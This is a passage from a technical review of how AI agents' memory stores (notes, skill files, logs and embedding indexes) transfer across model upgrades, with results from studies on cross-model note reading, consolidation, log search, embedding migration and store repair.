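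A translator for upgrades also has to work for models that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Yang and colleagues replaced up to six of the training models with models that the operators hadn't been trained on, including GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, and supplied only the new models' profiles. Rosetta Memory still had the best F1 score on 2WikiMultihopQA at every level of replacement. On MuSiQue it led in most cases and was close to the best method in the rest.

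Yang and colleagues also had seven models read one another's notes, which directly tests the moderate claim. Without translation, models scored an average of 13.7 F1 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes on HotpotQA, and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA. With translation, the gap disappeared and the average score roughly doubled on both datasets. The gap without translation is large, but it is based on 34 questions per dataset. The models also had instructions not to state the final answer in their notes, so each may have written hints that it could follow more easily than the others could.

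Yang and colleagues looked at each reader model's lowest score across three sequences of models. Translation raised that score for four of the six readers on HotpotQA and for three on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The main limit on applying these results to an upgrade is that the memory lasted for only one question. It started empty, and the model changed between steps of a two- to four-step task. The notes contained facts about films and people, not a user's preferences or a promise from six months earlier.

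### Facts written by newer models

Tests with models from 2026 give little support to the idea that a model remembers facts best from its own notes. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash each organize the same long conversations into a store of notes. The conversations came from LoCoMo, a collection of dialogues with questions about them. Each model then answered 1,540 questions using each store. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.2% with its own store, but 92.8% and 92.9% with the other two. DeepSeek V4 Flash also did slightly better with the others' stores, and only GPT-5.6 Luna did best with its own. But the notes linked to the original messages, so a model could open those when a note was hard for it to use.

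In *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 answered questions from their own and each other's notes, without access to the original conversation. In Mem0, which stores extracted facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with its own notes and 89% with those of Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model. GPT-6 Luna scored 80% with its own notes and 91% with Claude Opus 5.5's. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 95% with its own notes to 84% and 81% with the other models' notes, because it could not recover what they had left out.

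One of Peng's results might reflect an advantage models have in reading their own notes. In Zep, which stores facts as a graph, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 16 points higher than GPT-6 Luna on the graph Claude Opus 5.5 had written, but only 4 points higher on the one GPT-6 Luna had written. The difference could also arise because a stronger model gets more out of a fuller graph. Peng used a single conversation with 152 questions and ran each test once, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

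### Methods written by newer models

Facts about a conversation leave little room for a writer's habits. Instructions on how to do something leave more, and here the moderate claim holds up better. *SkillRevise* (2026) compares skill files from GPT-5.5 with versions revised for each model that used them, on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved:

| Model | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for the model |
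|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

GPT-5.5's skills helped every model, but the models differed in how well they followed its conventions for using tools and checking results. Kim and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. GPT-5-mini's average success rate on three programming benchmarks rose by 2.8 points with its own notes, by 1.3 with Qwen3-Coder's and by 0.3 with DeepSeek V3.2's. But Qwen3-Coder gained as much from GPT-5-mini's notes as from its own.

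Several results suggest that a larger model's notes do not always harm a smaller one. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), notes by a 122-billion-weight Qwen model raised a 27-billion-weight model's score from 54.1% to 63.5% on RoboSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that a skill library built with GPT-4o did not lower the success rate of any of the six models that used it. With this library, Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra's notes on steering a robot also helped weaker models.

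The format of the notes may account for some of these successes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large work as customer-service agents for a simulated bank and read each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without memory to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's. The models had to write each lesson as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". After a failure, they also received the correct sequence of actions, so their rules recorded the right answer more than their own approach. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

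### When the new model is the stronger one

Most of the evidence of harm comes from weaker models reading stronger models' notes, but in an upgrade the stronger model usually reads the weaker one's. *WikiSkill* (2026) describes a case very close to the spreadsheet example. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, filled its skills with workarounds such as single-line Python commands, which kept it from making errors. The same skills held back Gemini-3.5-Flash, which could otherwise have written one complete script for the task. Yet across the study's five benchmarks, models often did better with another model's skills than with their own. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) even reports that weaker models' records produced more transferable skills than stronger models' did, perhaps because those records contain more mistakes to learn from.

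A strong successor may also need less help than the notes provide. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same memory of earlier bug fixes and had each attempt 99 new ones. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a short structured summary of a related fix. The two strongest did worse with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The pattern remained when the researchers supplied the correct earlier fix by hand, so poor retrieval doesn't explain it. They attribute it to the memory displacing reasoning that would have led a strong model to the bug anyway.

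This is the most worrying result for an operator who upgrades to a much better model, although each model had only one run. It doesn't show that the writer's habits were responsible, because Claude Opus 4.8 didn't also read its own notes. If Chen and colleagues are right, its own notes might have distracted it too, and translation would not solve the problem. They recommend a short trial of each model without memory before giving it any.

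None of these studies transfers ordinary notes between the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* warns that the direction of a change matters, so a good result from one model to another doesn't guarantee a good result in the opposite direction.

### Using these methods after an upgrade

MemCollab would be hard to apply to an inherited memory store. It retrieves only entries from comparisons in which the current model took part, and a successor has taken part in none. The operator would have to run the successor on old tasks and compare its attempts with its predecessor's. That is possible for invoices, where somebody can check the result, but not for a note such as "User likes short answers", because there is no second attempt to compare.

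*Skill Transfer* (2026) also compares attempts but keeps the existing instructions. It lines up a strong model's attempts with a weak model's, finds the steps where the weak model goes wrong, and patches the skill until the gap narrows. An upgrade would more often require removing steps that the new model doesn't need. Rewriting can also make notes less useful. When Kim and colleagues had a model adapt retrieved notes to each new task, the agent did better than with no notes but worse than with the originals.

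Another possibility is to write notes that different models can use without translation. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) trains a separate 8-billion-weight writer by testing how well one fixed reader uses its notes. The notes then helped six readers from four model families extract information from documents. Phi-4-14B, for example, improved from 38.3 to 46.6 F1. These gains are measured against having no memory, so they don't show whether each reader would have done better with notes made for it. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* suggests the simpler precaution of drawing on several models' records. Skills based on such records reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's.

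Both approaches have to be in place before the upgrade. For notes that already exist, a translator has to guess which parts are habits. It might delete "50 rows at a time" as a quirk of the old model when the spreadsheet software actually cuts off longer requests. If the note had included a reason, such as "because I lose track in longer sheets", the successor could have decided for itself whether to keep the limit.

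## The view that each new model should make its own notes from the original record

A model that writes a note has to guess what will matter later. In January, the office agent's old model guessed that the date of the billing migration would matter and that the bank's approval wouldn't. Its successor could correct that guess by reading the finance message itself, but not by reading the note more carefully. Supporters of this view therefore want operators to keep the raw history and have each new model write its own notes from it. MemCollab also produces new notes when the model changes, but it requires models to attempt tasks again, while this approach needs only the old record.

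The argument assumes that newer models are better at choosing what to keep. The main evidence is *The components of agent memory* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own models, which treats each note as a prediction. A model that writes down a rule predicts that the same pattern will come up again, and a model that writes down a checked fact predicts that a later session will use it without checking it again. A predecessor makes these predictions without information about which model will read the notes.

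### Note-taking across generations of Claude

In one experiment, Claude queried a database to answer a series of questions from a benchmark called Continual Learning Bench. After each answer, it learned the correct one and could write a note. The next question began in a new session, and only the memory directory carried over. A model could improve by recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and turning the result into a rule. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, describes how far each model got:

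| Model | What it kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of guesses it had not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that separated checked facts from unconfirmed ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections to wrong answers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

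Memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, according to Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary. The older Claude Opus 5 gained the most, rising from 0.564 to about 0.82, and the three models finished within about 0.02 of each other. On this test, at least, the large improvement in note-taking came before Claude Opus 5, so an operator moving to Claude Opus 5.5 has less reason to redo notes written by Claude Opus 5 than notes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

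Anthropic also had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red, in which badges mark the player's progress, with an editable memory folder. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders. It had made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. As the game changed, these records kept going out of date, and managing them took more and more of the model's effort. Near the end, it began a fourth "main" memory folder and used 17 steps to create six files and delete nine without making a move in the game.

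At the same stage, Claude Fable 5 had four badges and ten files, nine of them in two folders and one, global.md, at the top level. It left out what the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it wrote that it should change the timing of its button presses after three or more failures, because this had worked immediately. That single success could have been luck. A successor could not tell from the note alone, but it could look for other attempts if it had the transcript.

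The badges don't measure note-taking alone, since Claude Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in other ways. More importantly for an upgrade, every model in both experiments worked from its own notes. Anthropic didn't give Claude Fable 5 the 413 files that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written, or ask it to write new notes from Claude Sonnet 3.7's transcripts. The study supports the premise that newer models choose better what to write down, but it doesn't test whether making new notes from a predecessor's original record helps.

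### Instructions about what to record

An operator's instructions also affect what a model stores in memory. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 both benefited clearly from memory when Anthropic told them only that a folder was available. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of that benefit. That rule would have excluded confirmed answers and tested methods, which made up much of what Claude Opus 5 chose to store.

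Older models needed more direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering less than half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Anthropic nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by telling it to read its files first and to test its explanations. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that explicit instructions raised an unnamed older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, and that model is probably Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lorica advises operators to reconsider their memory instructions whenever they change models. But new instructions affect only new notes. If an operator told the old model to record only failures, its notes won't show what worked, and the successor would have to find that in the transcripts.

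Letting a recent model choose what to keep doesn't always work either. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes a test of three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna on small grid puzzles. Each puzzle returned later with new inputs, so the agent couldn't reuse its old answer. One agent loaded its saved skills on almost all of the 175 returns, but the skills contained only general advice and barely reduced costs. When the researchers told the same agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, memory eliminated 17% to 62% of the costs that the benchmark counts as avoidable through learning.

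These findings are compatible. The rule about failures restricted what the model could record, while the instruction to keep a program specified what would be useful when a puzzle came back. A successor that rewrites old notes may likewise need to know what the agent will do next, which the record of its past work doesn't always show.

### How consolidation works

Dreaming, Anthropic's consolidation process, is the closest available tool to what this view recommends. After an upgrade, the operator could choose the new model to run it and supply the predecessor's notes and transcripts. Dreaming creates a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, so the operator could compare the two before switching. Anthropic also lets operators decide whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for human review. Each run takes at most 100 transcripts, so an agent with 2,000 past sessions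 would need at least 20 runs to cover them all.

The old store is one of the inputs, so the successor revises its predecessor's notes rather than starting afresh. A mistaken assumption in those notes could influence how it reads the transcripts, but the notes also help it find what mattered in a long record. The store records the session each note came from, so a person who doubts a note can find the right transcript.

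ChatGPT users have less control over the equivalent process. Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, points out that users can't restore an earlier version of the synthesized summary. Switching back to the older saved-memory system doesn't undo a revision.

In one case from the Pokémon experiment, consolidation corrected a false note. To reach Cerulean City, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its western entrance to its eastern exit. A one-way drop near the entrance sends the player back toward the start. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side instead of the western. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed, marked Mt. Moon as finished and walked over the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude attributed the setback to walking too far west and kept the false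 note.

Anthropic then ran the game from this point with and without consolidation. Without it, Claude relied on the false note, went over the drop three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean City. With it, Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note, then went straight back to Mt. Moon and got through. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows why supporters of this view want the original record. The false note was clear and plausible, and a stronger model reading it alone would have had little reason to doubt it.

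### Rebuilding notes from source documents

The study's best evidence for starting again from the originals comes from a legal task. Claude read contracts for a simulated company acquisition, built a wiki (a set of linked pages that organizes information by subject) and used it to write a brief. Several agents edited a shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote one another's entries, and the brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders looked for. Anthropic had Claude examine the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and rebuild it. This time, one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word. The new version captured all 57 facts, according to Lorica.

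If Anthropic had kept only the first wiki, editing could not have restored the 16 missing facts. But both attempts used the same model, and the improvement came from better instructions and from preventing agents from overwriting one another. The result therefore supports keeping the contracts more than it supports using a newer model.

A larger experiment used about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude Opus 5 agents built a wiki over 128 sessions, and Anthropic graded the answers to 25 questions. Claude met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the finished wiki alone, and 61% with both. It also used about 20,000 fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per question with both than with search alone. On 24 merger questions, most of which required information from several files, Claude met 87% of the criteria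 with a wiki and 73% with search alone.

The wiki did not clearly help on a task where most answers were in a single document. In another case, Claude summarized 10 documents totaling 115 KB in a 68-page wiki that was much longer, at 203 KB.

### Searching the logs and skipping the notes

Some developers would go further and have the agent search its raw history each time instead of keeping notes. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) makes this case for Hatchery, a company with a product to sell. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods such as search and learning outperform systems built on human knowledge of a subject. Kumar's system records every event in a log, which the agent searches with text queries and SQL, a database query language. If asked in April to send an invoice, the office agent could look up every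 message about billing since January and find the bank's condition.

Kumar argues that summarizing discards information before anyone knows which task will need it. Mem0, for instance, has a model extract separate facts from each new message and drops the original wording. An agent that searches a log, by contrast, summarizes only after seeing the question. Kumar doesn't rule out summaries derived from a permanent log, since these can always be remade.

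Kumar reports that log search matched or beat specialized memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that it improved as the models did. With strong models, dreaming brought no gain over the logs. If this holds generally, changing the model would be simple, because the successor would have no old notes to interpret and would just write better searches. Even a complete log depends on the predecessor, because it contains the old model's replies and only the files and web pages that model chose to open.

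Anthropic's results suggest that the finding about dreaming depends on the task. Claude Opus 5 is also a strong model, and a wiki improved its answers when the information was spread over many documents. Memory benchmarks often test recall of something a person said in one or two places, which search alone can find.

In a small test at the company Workloft, searching documents directly recovered exact facts more often than using a memory system built from them. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall*, used 204 documents from the company's agents and 40 questions, each asking for one distinctive detail such as a model name or web domain. Direct search returned the detail among its first five passages 97.5% of the time. Hindsight, a memory system that consolidates documents into a graph of facts, did so 60% of the time. In 11 of its 16 misses, the detail wasn't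 anywhere in what it returned. The questions depended on exact wording, where consolidated notes are weakest. The "raw" documents were themselves summaries of earlier sessions, so the test measures the loss from summarizing a second time.

### Rules that the agent doesn't think to look up

An agent that relies on search has to know that there is something to search for. When an account manager asks the office agent to send a client an invoice, nothing in the request suggests looking for a rule about sign-off. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) tested situations like this one. Zhang first built a deliberately simple memory, BRIDGE, which writes short notes and searches them. It roughly equaled the best earlier system on two standard benchmarks, which supports Kumar's doubts about elaborate memory systems. Zhang then wrote 100 scenarios in which the agent had to apply a remembered rule or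 pattern that the request never mentioned.

No design was best at every task. LangMem, which stores separate facts, was best at applying rules. BRIDGE was best at continuing a pattern, such as a style that the user had demonstrated, because extracting separate facts removes the form of an example. BRIDGE found the relevant rules, but the model reading them often failed to apply them. Displaying the rule more prominently closed most of that gap.

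This favors keeping at least a short list of standing rules that the agent receives at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, whichever comes first, and leaves the rest for the agent to open when needed. The list has to stay short because models follow long instruction files less reliably, and any mistake in it affects every session.

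Agents also don't always need access to old transcripts. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that letting agents search past sessions didn't help on software tasks when they already had other sources of context, even though theahura's company had built a product on the assumption that it would. In programming, the finished code records most of what the agent needs. An agent that deals with promises and preferences usually has no equivalent record, so the result may not apply to it.

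Keeping everything can do harm once facts change. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A raw log carries the same risk because it keeps outdated messages alongside current ones.

### The cost of rereading

Having a strong model read text costs much more than storing it. Anthropic needed 128 sessions to build the Stainless wiki, and an operator who rebuilt such a wiki for every new model might have to pay for that work every few months. The wiki saves 20,000 tokens per question, so rebuilding it would recover its cost only if people asked enough questions before the next upgrade.

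Searching the logs without rebuilding the notes avoids that work and can use few tokens for simple lookups. In Workloft's test, direct search gave the reader 246 tokens per question, compared with 3,799 from the consolidated memory. Questions that require many searches use more tokens, and the agent has to repeat the searches each time a similar question comes up. An operator could limit the work by having the successor rebuild only the notes that affect important actions, such as those about billing and client emails, and search the logs for everything else.

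### Errors in the new notes

The successor can also make mistakes when it rewrites the notes. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that repeated consolidation first helped agents and then harmed them. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the score was 0.64 when the memory drew on 8 examples but 0.20 when it drew on 128, no better than with no memory. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, scores rose for about the first 20 updates, but by the hundredth they were lower than with no memory.

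The researchers also began one memory with notes from GPT-5.4, their strongest model, and had three smaller Qwen models continue to update it. The notes became less useful in all three cases, even though the models worked from the same pool of past attempts. In an upgrade, a stronger model would usually take over from a weaker one, so the decline might be smaller. Still, access to the past attempts didn't prevent the decline, and an operator can't assume the latest version of a memory is the best.

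These results are a reason to rebuild the notes from the original record once per upgrade and to avoid repeatedly revising earlier revisions. They also make it important to keep the old notes, so that the operator can test the successor on a sample of past tasks with each version and go back if the new notes do worse. Direct measurements of how well models repair old notes with and without the raw history give a better idea of what a rebuild can recover.

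### Privacy, deletion and missing records

Complete transcripts contain much more personal information than notes do. The office agent's record might include clients' bank details, an employee's explanation for a sick day and documents someone attached by mistake. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in many circumstances people can have their data erased. Possible usefulness to a future model is a weak reason for keeping everything indefinitely, because it would justify keeping any data.

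Kumar's proposal is particularly hard to reconcile with these duties because it depends on a log that nobody alters. An operator would need a way to remove a person's data from the log and from every note derived from it. According to i-SCOOP, deleting a memory store in Managed Agents removes all of its memories and their earlier versions. The session log is a separate record, so if the operator deletes a client's details only from the notes, a successor that rebuilds its notes from the log may bring them back.

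Many operators will not have the full record when they need it. Some delete transcripts on a schedule, and others never store them. Anthropic offers an arrangement called zero data retention, under which it keeps no data after returning a response. The memory tool's files remain available because the developer stores them. If the developer didn't also save the conversations, a successor can inherit years of notes with no transcripts.

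In that situation, the operator can still look for the originals elsewhere. The finance message about billing may be in the sender's mailbox, and the contract with the bank may be in the company's files. If only some transcripts survive, a successor that writes new notes from those alone will leave out everything from the missing sessions. The operator has to keep the predecessor's notes for those sessions, preferably labeled as no longer having sources.

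## How much is lost at the handover, and at which step

If an agent does worse after its model changes, the new model may be weaker at the task, or the memory store it inherited may be a poor fit. An operator can separate these causes only by knowing how the new model would have done with a store of its own. Ankit Goyal and Jaideep Ray of LinkedIn made that comparison in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They also traced wrong answers to the step where the information was lost, and tried to repair the stores.

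### Two models and two stores

Goyal and Ray used a crossed design with two open-weight models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model turned the same history into a memory store, then answered questions from both its own store and the other model's. Qwen's loss from inheriting Llama's store is its score with its own store minus its score with Llama's. Qwen reads both stores, so its general ability cancels out. Ravindran's pilot lacked this control because it compared the new model's success with the old model's.

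The test used 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. The questions covered direct facts, facts that had changed, contradictions, facts linked through several steps, and things with more than one name. Names and answers, such as a project's deadline, were random codes that neither model could have seen in training. Guessing therefore scored almost nothing, and software could check for the exact code without a model judging the answers. But the histories are less natural than real conversations, and a code can't be partly right the way a note such as "billing migration likely done by March" can.

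The study compared four formats: raw history, retrieved passages, notes and fixed-schema records. The retrieved passages were the eight pieces of transcript that a similarity search ranked highest. Notes could take up to 128 KiB (about 130,000 characters), and both models used the same schema for their records. Only notes and fixed-schema records need a model to write them, so raw history and retrieved passages have one score per reader.

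| Format and reader | Correct with own store | Correct with the other model's store | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, Llama reading | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
| Notes, Qwen reading | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |
| Fixed-schema records, Llama reading | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 |
| Fixed-schema records, Qwen reading | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 |
| Raw history, Llama reading | 71.2% | | |
| Raw history, Qwen reading | 91.1% | | |
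| Retrieved passages, Llama reading | 53.5% | | |
| Retrieved passages, Qwen reading | 56.5% | | |

Note-taking reduced accuracy much more than the handover did. Qwen answered 91.1% of the questions correctly from the full transcript but only 47.2% from its own notes, a loss of 44 points before any change of model. When it inherited Llama's notes instead, its accuracy fell another 13 points.

### Retained performance

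Goyal and Ray express the effect of a handover as the share of the reader's own-store performance that remains:

retained performance = (score with the inherited store − chance) / (score with the reader's own store − chance)

A value of 1 means that the inherited store was as good as one the reader had written itself. Chance was practically zero in this study, so the average scores give these results:

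- Qwen reading Llama's notes: 33.9 / 47.2 ≈ 0.72
- Llama reading Qwen's notes: 47.5 / 37.6 ≈ 1.26

Qwen lost more than a quarter of its performance (a ratio of 0.72), while Llama gained about a quarter (1.26). An operator replacing Llama with Qwen would therefore see a serious loss, and one making the opposite switch would see an improvement. The two effects nearly cancel in the average, 0.99, which would wrongly suggest that changing the model made almost no difference.

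Goyal and Ray calculated the ratio separately for each history and then averaged the ratios, which gave a gain of 1.5% rather than the 1% loss implied by the ratios above. A history on which the reader's own notes did badly can produce a very high ratio, which pulls the average up.

Before collecting the main results, they had recorded four claims and a threshold of 5 points for each. Two of the claims failed.

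| Planned claim | Estimate in points | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose performance when another model inherits them | −1.5 | No |
| Notes lose more than fixed-schema records do | −1.5 | No |
| A half-converted search index is less accurate than a fully converted one | +7.0 | Yes |
| Repair with the raw history beats repair from the notes alone | +8.9 | Yes |

Both claims that failed averaged the results from the two directions. The paper's statement that a fixed schema transfers better than notes therefore rests on the results for each direction separately, which were not among the planned tests. Still, the difference between the directions is far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

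### What the average does measure

The average hides how an individual upgrade would turn out, but it answers a different question, whether models do better with their own notes. Suppose that a score is the sum of the reader's ability, the quality of the notes, and a bonus *m* when the reader wrote them. If Qwen's notes are better than Llama's by *d*, then:

- Llama's change when it inherits Qwen's notes is *d* − *m* = +9.9
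- Qwen's change when it inherits Llama's notes is −*d* − *m* = −13.3

Solving these gives *d* = 11.6 and *m* = 1.7. Qwen's notes added nearly 12 points more than Llama's for either reader, while a model's familiarity with its own notes added less than 2. The real effects may not simply add together, but both models clearly did better with Qwen's notes.

This is probably because Qwen's notes contained more of the answers. In preliminary tests on 12 other histories, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's took up slightly more space. Goyal and Ray had planned to require 90%, but no version of the notes reached it, so they lowered the minimum to 60%.

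This counts against the view that notes suit the model that wrote them, at least for plain facts. Much was lost at the handover when a worse note-taker had written the store. The result is weaker evidence about notes on how to do a task, because a random code leaves little room for a writer's habits. MemCollab tested task notes and found that a Qwen model's notes made a Llama model perform worse.

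### Why the fixed schema made so little difference

A model filling in a fixed-schema record only has to extract the value, because the schema already sets the relation's name, the source fields and the lookup method. A model writing notes also has to decide whether to mention a fact such as a deadline, merge it with another fact or leave it out. Averaged over both directions, accuracy changed by 0.04 points when the writer changed, with a margin of error of 0.2.

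This result supports the view that memory can move to any model more than any other in the study. But Goyal and Ray designed the schema from the same event fields they used to generate the histories, so it had a place for every fact the questions covered. They designed it before seeing the results and didn't tune it to improve them. A company's schema would rarely fit so well, and if it lacked a field for something like the bank's approval, both models' records could be equally bad.

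A model using notes received about 111 KiB of text at once, while a model using records could look up particular facts in a larger store. Being able to look facts up probably explains why both models did better with records than with the full transcript, but the study can't separate this benefit from that of the schema.

### Writing, retrieval and reading

To find out where answers went missing, Goyal and Ray tested each reader under three conditions: with the memory as usual, with exactly the stored items that should contain the answer, and with the original event. If *a* stands for accuracy, the losses are:

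- retrieval loss = *a*(stored items) − *a*(usual memory)
- writing loss = *a*(original event) − *a*(stored items)
- remaining loss = 1 − *a*(original event)

| Step | Notes | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 46.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Retrieval | 3.6 points | 36.4 points |
| Remaining, including reading | 8.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Total shortfall from 100% | 58.4 points | 45.0 points |

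Writing accounts for 80% of the shortfall with notes, and retrieval for 81% with passages. The passages kept the transcript intact, but the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. The search used similarity alone, without keyword search or a second model to rerank the results, so a better one would probably miss less.

The 80% figure is the share of loss that occurs in writing when models rely on notes in general, not at a handover specifically. The table measures loss as the distance from a perfect score and pools all four combinations of writer and reader, so half of it comes from models reading their own notes. When Qwen read Llama's notes, the writing share was higher, at 88.8%.

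"Writing loss" can also include misunderstanding. If a reader misreads the right note but would have understood the original event, the error still counts as writing loss. The split therefore can't show by itself that the information was missing from the note.

Goyal and Ray tested whether unfamiliar wording was the problem by having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style, which should have raised accuracy if it was. Accuracy instead fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes, which is good evidence that style was not the main problem. It fell by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's notes, but this mostly shows that Llama was bad at rewriting, since the attempt reached only 42% of the intended notes and Llama dropped exact codes from 46% of its rewrites. Rosetta Memory's translation worked better on its own tests, but its write operator could add facts from the original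 evidence.

Other experiments also found much of the loss at the writing step. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, tested memories of web pages that an agent had visited. A model summarized each page without knowing the later questions, and a model answered those questions in a separate call, with and without the memory. When a page contained the answer, the full text raised the share of correct answers by 34 percentage points and the summary by 3. Only 18% of the summaries still contained the answer. Those that did raised accuracy by 25 points, and the rest gave no benefit.

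Even with the full page, the reader in the main run failed on 54% of the questions whose answers the page contained, so keeping the text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The summaries averaged 323 tokens for pages of about 9,200, and the writer wasn't told to preserve names and numbers.

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed retrieval from the comparison by giving Qwen3.5-27B the complete contents of memory stores built by seven existing systems. The model answered simple factual questions less accurately with each store than with the full conversation. The stores could have lacked details or held them in a form that was hard to use. On harder questions, about dates or several linked facts, the model was 5 to 17 points more accurate when it saw only the sessions that held the evidence than when it saw the full conversation.

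### Changing the embedding model

An operator who switches to a better embedding model might apply it only to new notes and leave the old vectors in the index. The two models' vectors aren't comparable, but if they have the same length, the software reports no error.

Goyal and Ray tested this with two versions of one embedding model, bge-large-en v1.0 and v1.5, which both produce 1,024 numbers per text. They compared an index of old vectors with one that was half old and half new and one that was fully converted. They also calculated an upper limit by assuming that every query went to whichever index would find the answer.

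| Index | Correct answers | Necessary evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Old vectors only | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| New vectors only | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Ideal choice between the indexes | 59.6% | 65.1% |

Full conversion gained 11.90 points over the old index and the mixed index gained 4.96, so stopping halfway lost nearly 60% of the possible improvement. Much of that loss comes from converting only half the index, since half of the full gain would be 5.95 points. The two versions of the embedding model are closely related, so a switch between unrelated models could do more damage.

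Other studies found larger losses. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that searches with two versions of the same model family returned noticeably different results, and warns that mixing them severely degrades retrieval. In *PoTAS* (2026), the performance of image-and-text searches dropped sharply when gradual conversion began and recovered slowly. Converting an index gradually could therefore make the agent worse for a while before it improves.

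Converting everything is cheap for most agents. It cost Goyal and Ray about 1.3 cents per history. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* quotes OpenAI prices of 2 to 13 cents per million tokens, so converting a store of 10 million tokens would cost between 20 cents and $1.30. The operator can build the new index separately, test it, and switch only when it is complete.

For very large collections, an adapter can postpone the work. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a small function *g* that converts a query's new vector into the old model's space, so that the search can keep using the old index. The operator embeds a sample of *N* documents with both models and trains *g* to minimize the average squared error:

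(1/*N*) Σ |*g*(new vector of document *j*) − old vector of document *j*|²

*When the Bill Falls* (2026) reports that this method reaches 95% to 99% of the recall of full re-embedding and adds less than 10 microseconds per query. But it argues that reusing an old index only delays a complete migration, because the operator eventually has to encode every item with the new model.

### Repairing an inherited store

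Goyal and Ray also tested whether the new model could repair what it inherited. They gave it three budgets and counted a repair as successful if the new model then reached at least 90% of the score it got with a fresh store of its own.

| Repair | Qwen takes over from Llama | Llama takes over from Qwen | Median cost of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild notes with the raw history | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 | $0.76 |
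| Rewrite notes without the raw history | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | |
| Compute new embeddings for passages | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild fixed-schema records | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | About $0 |

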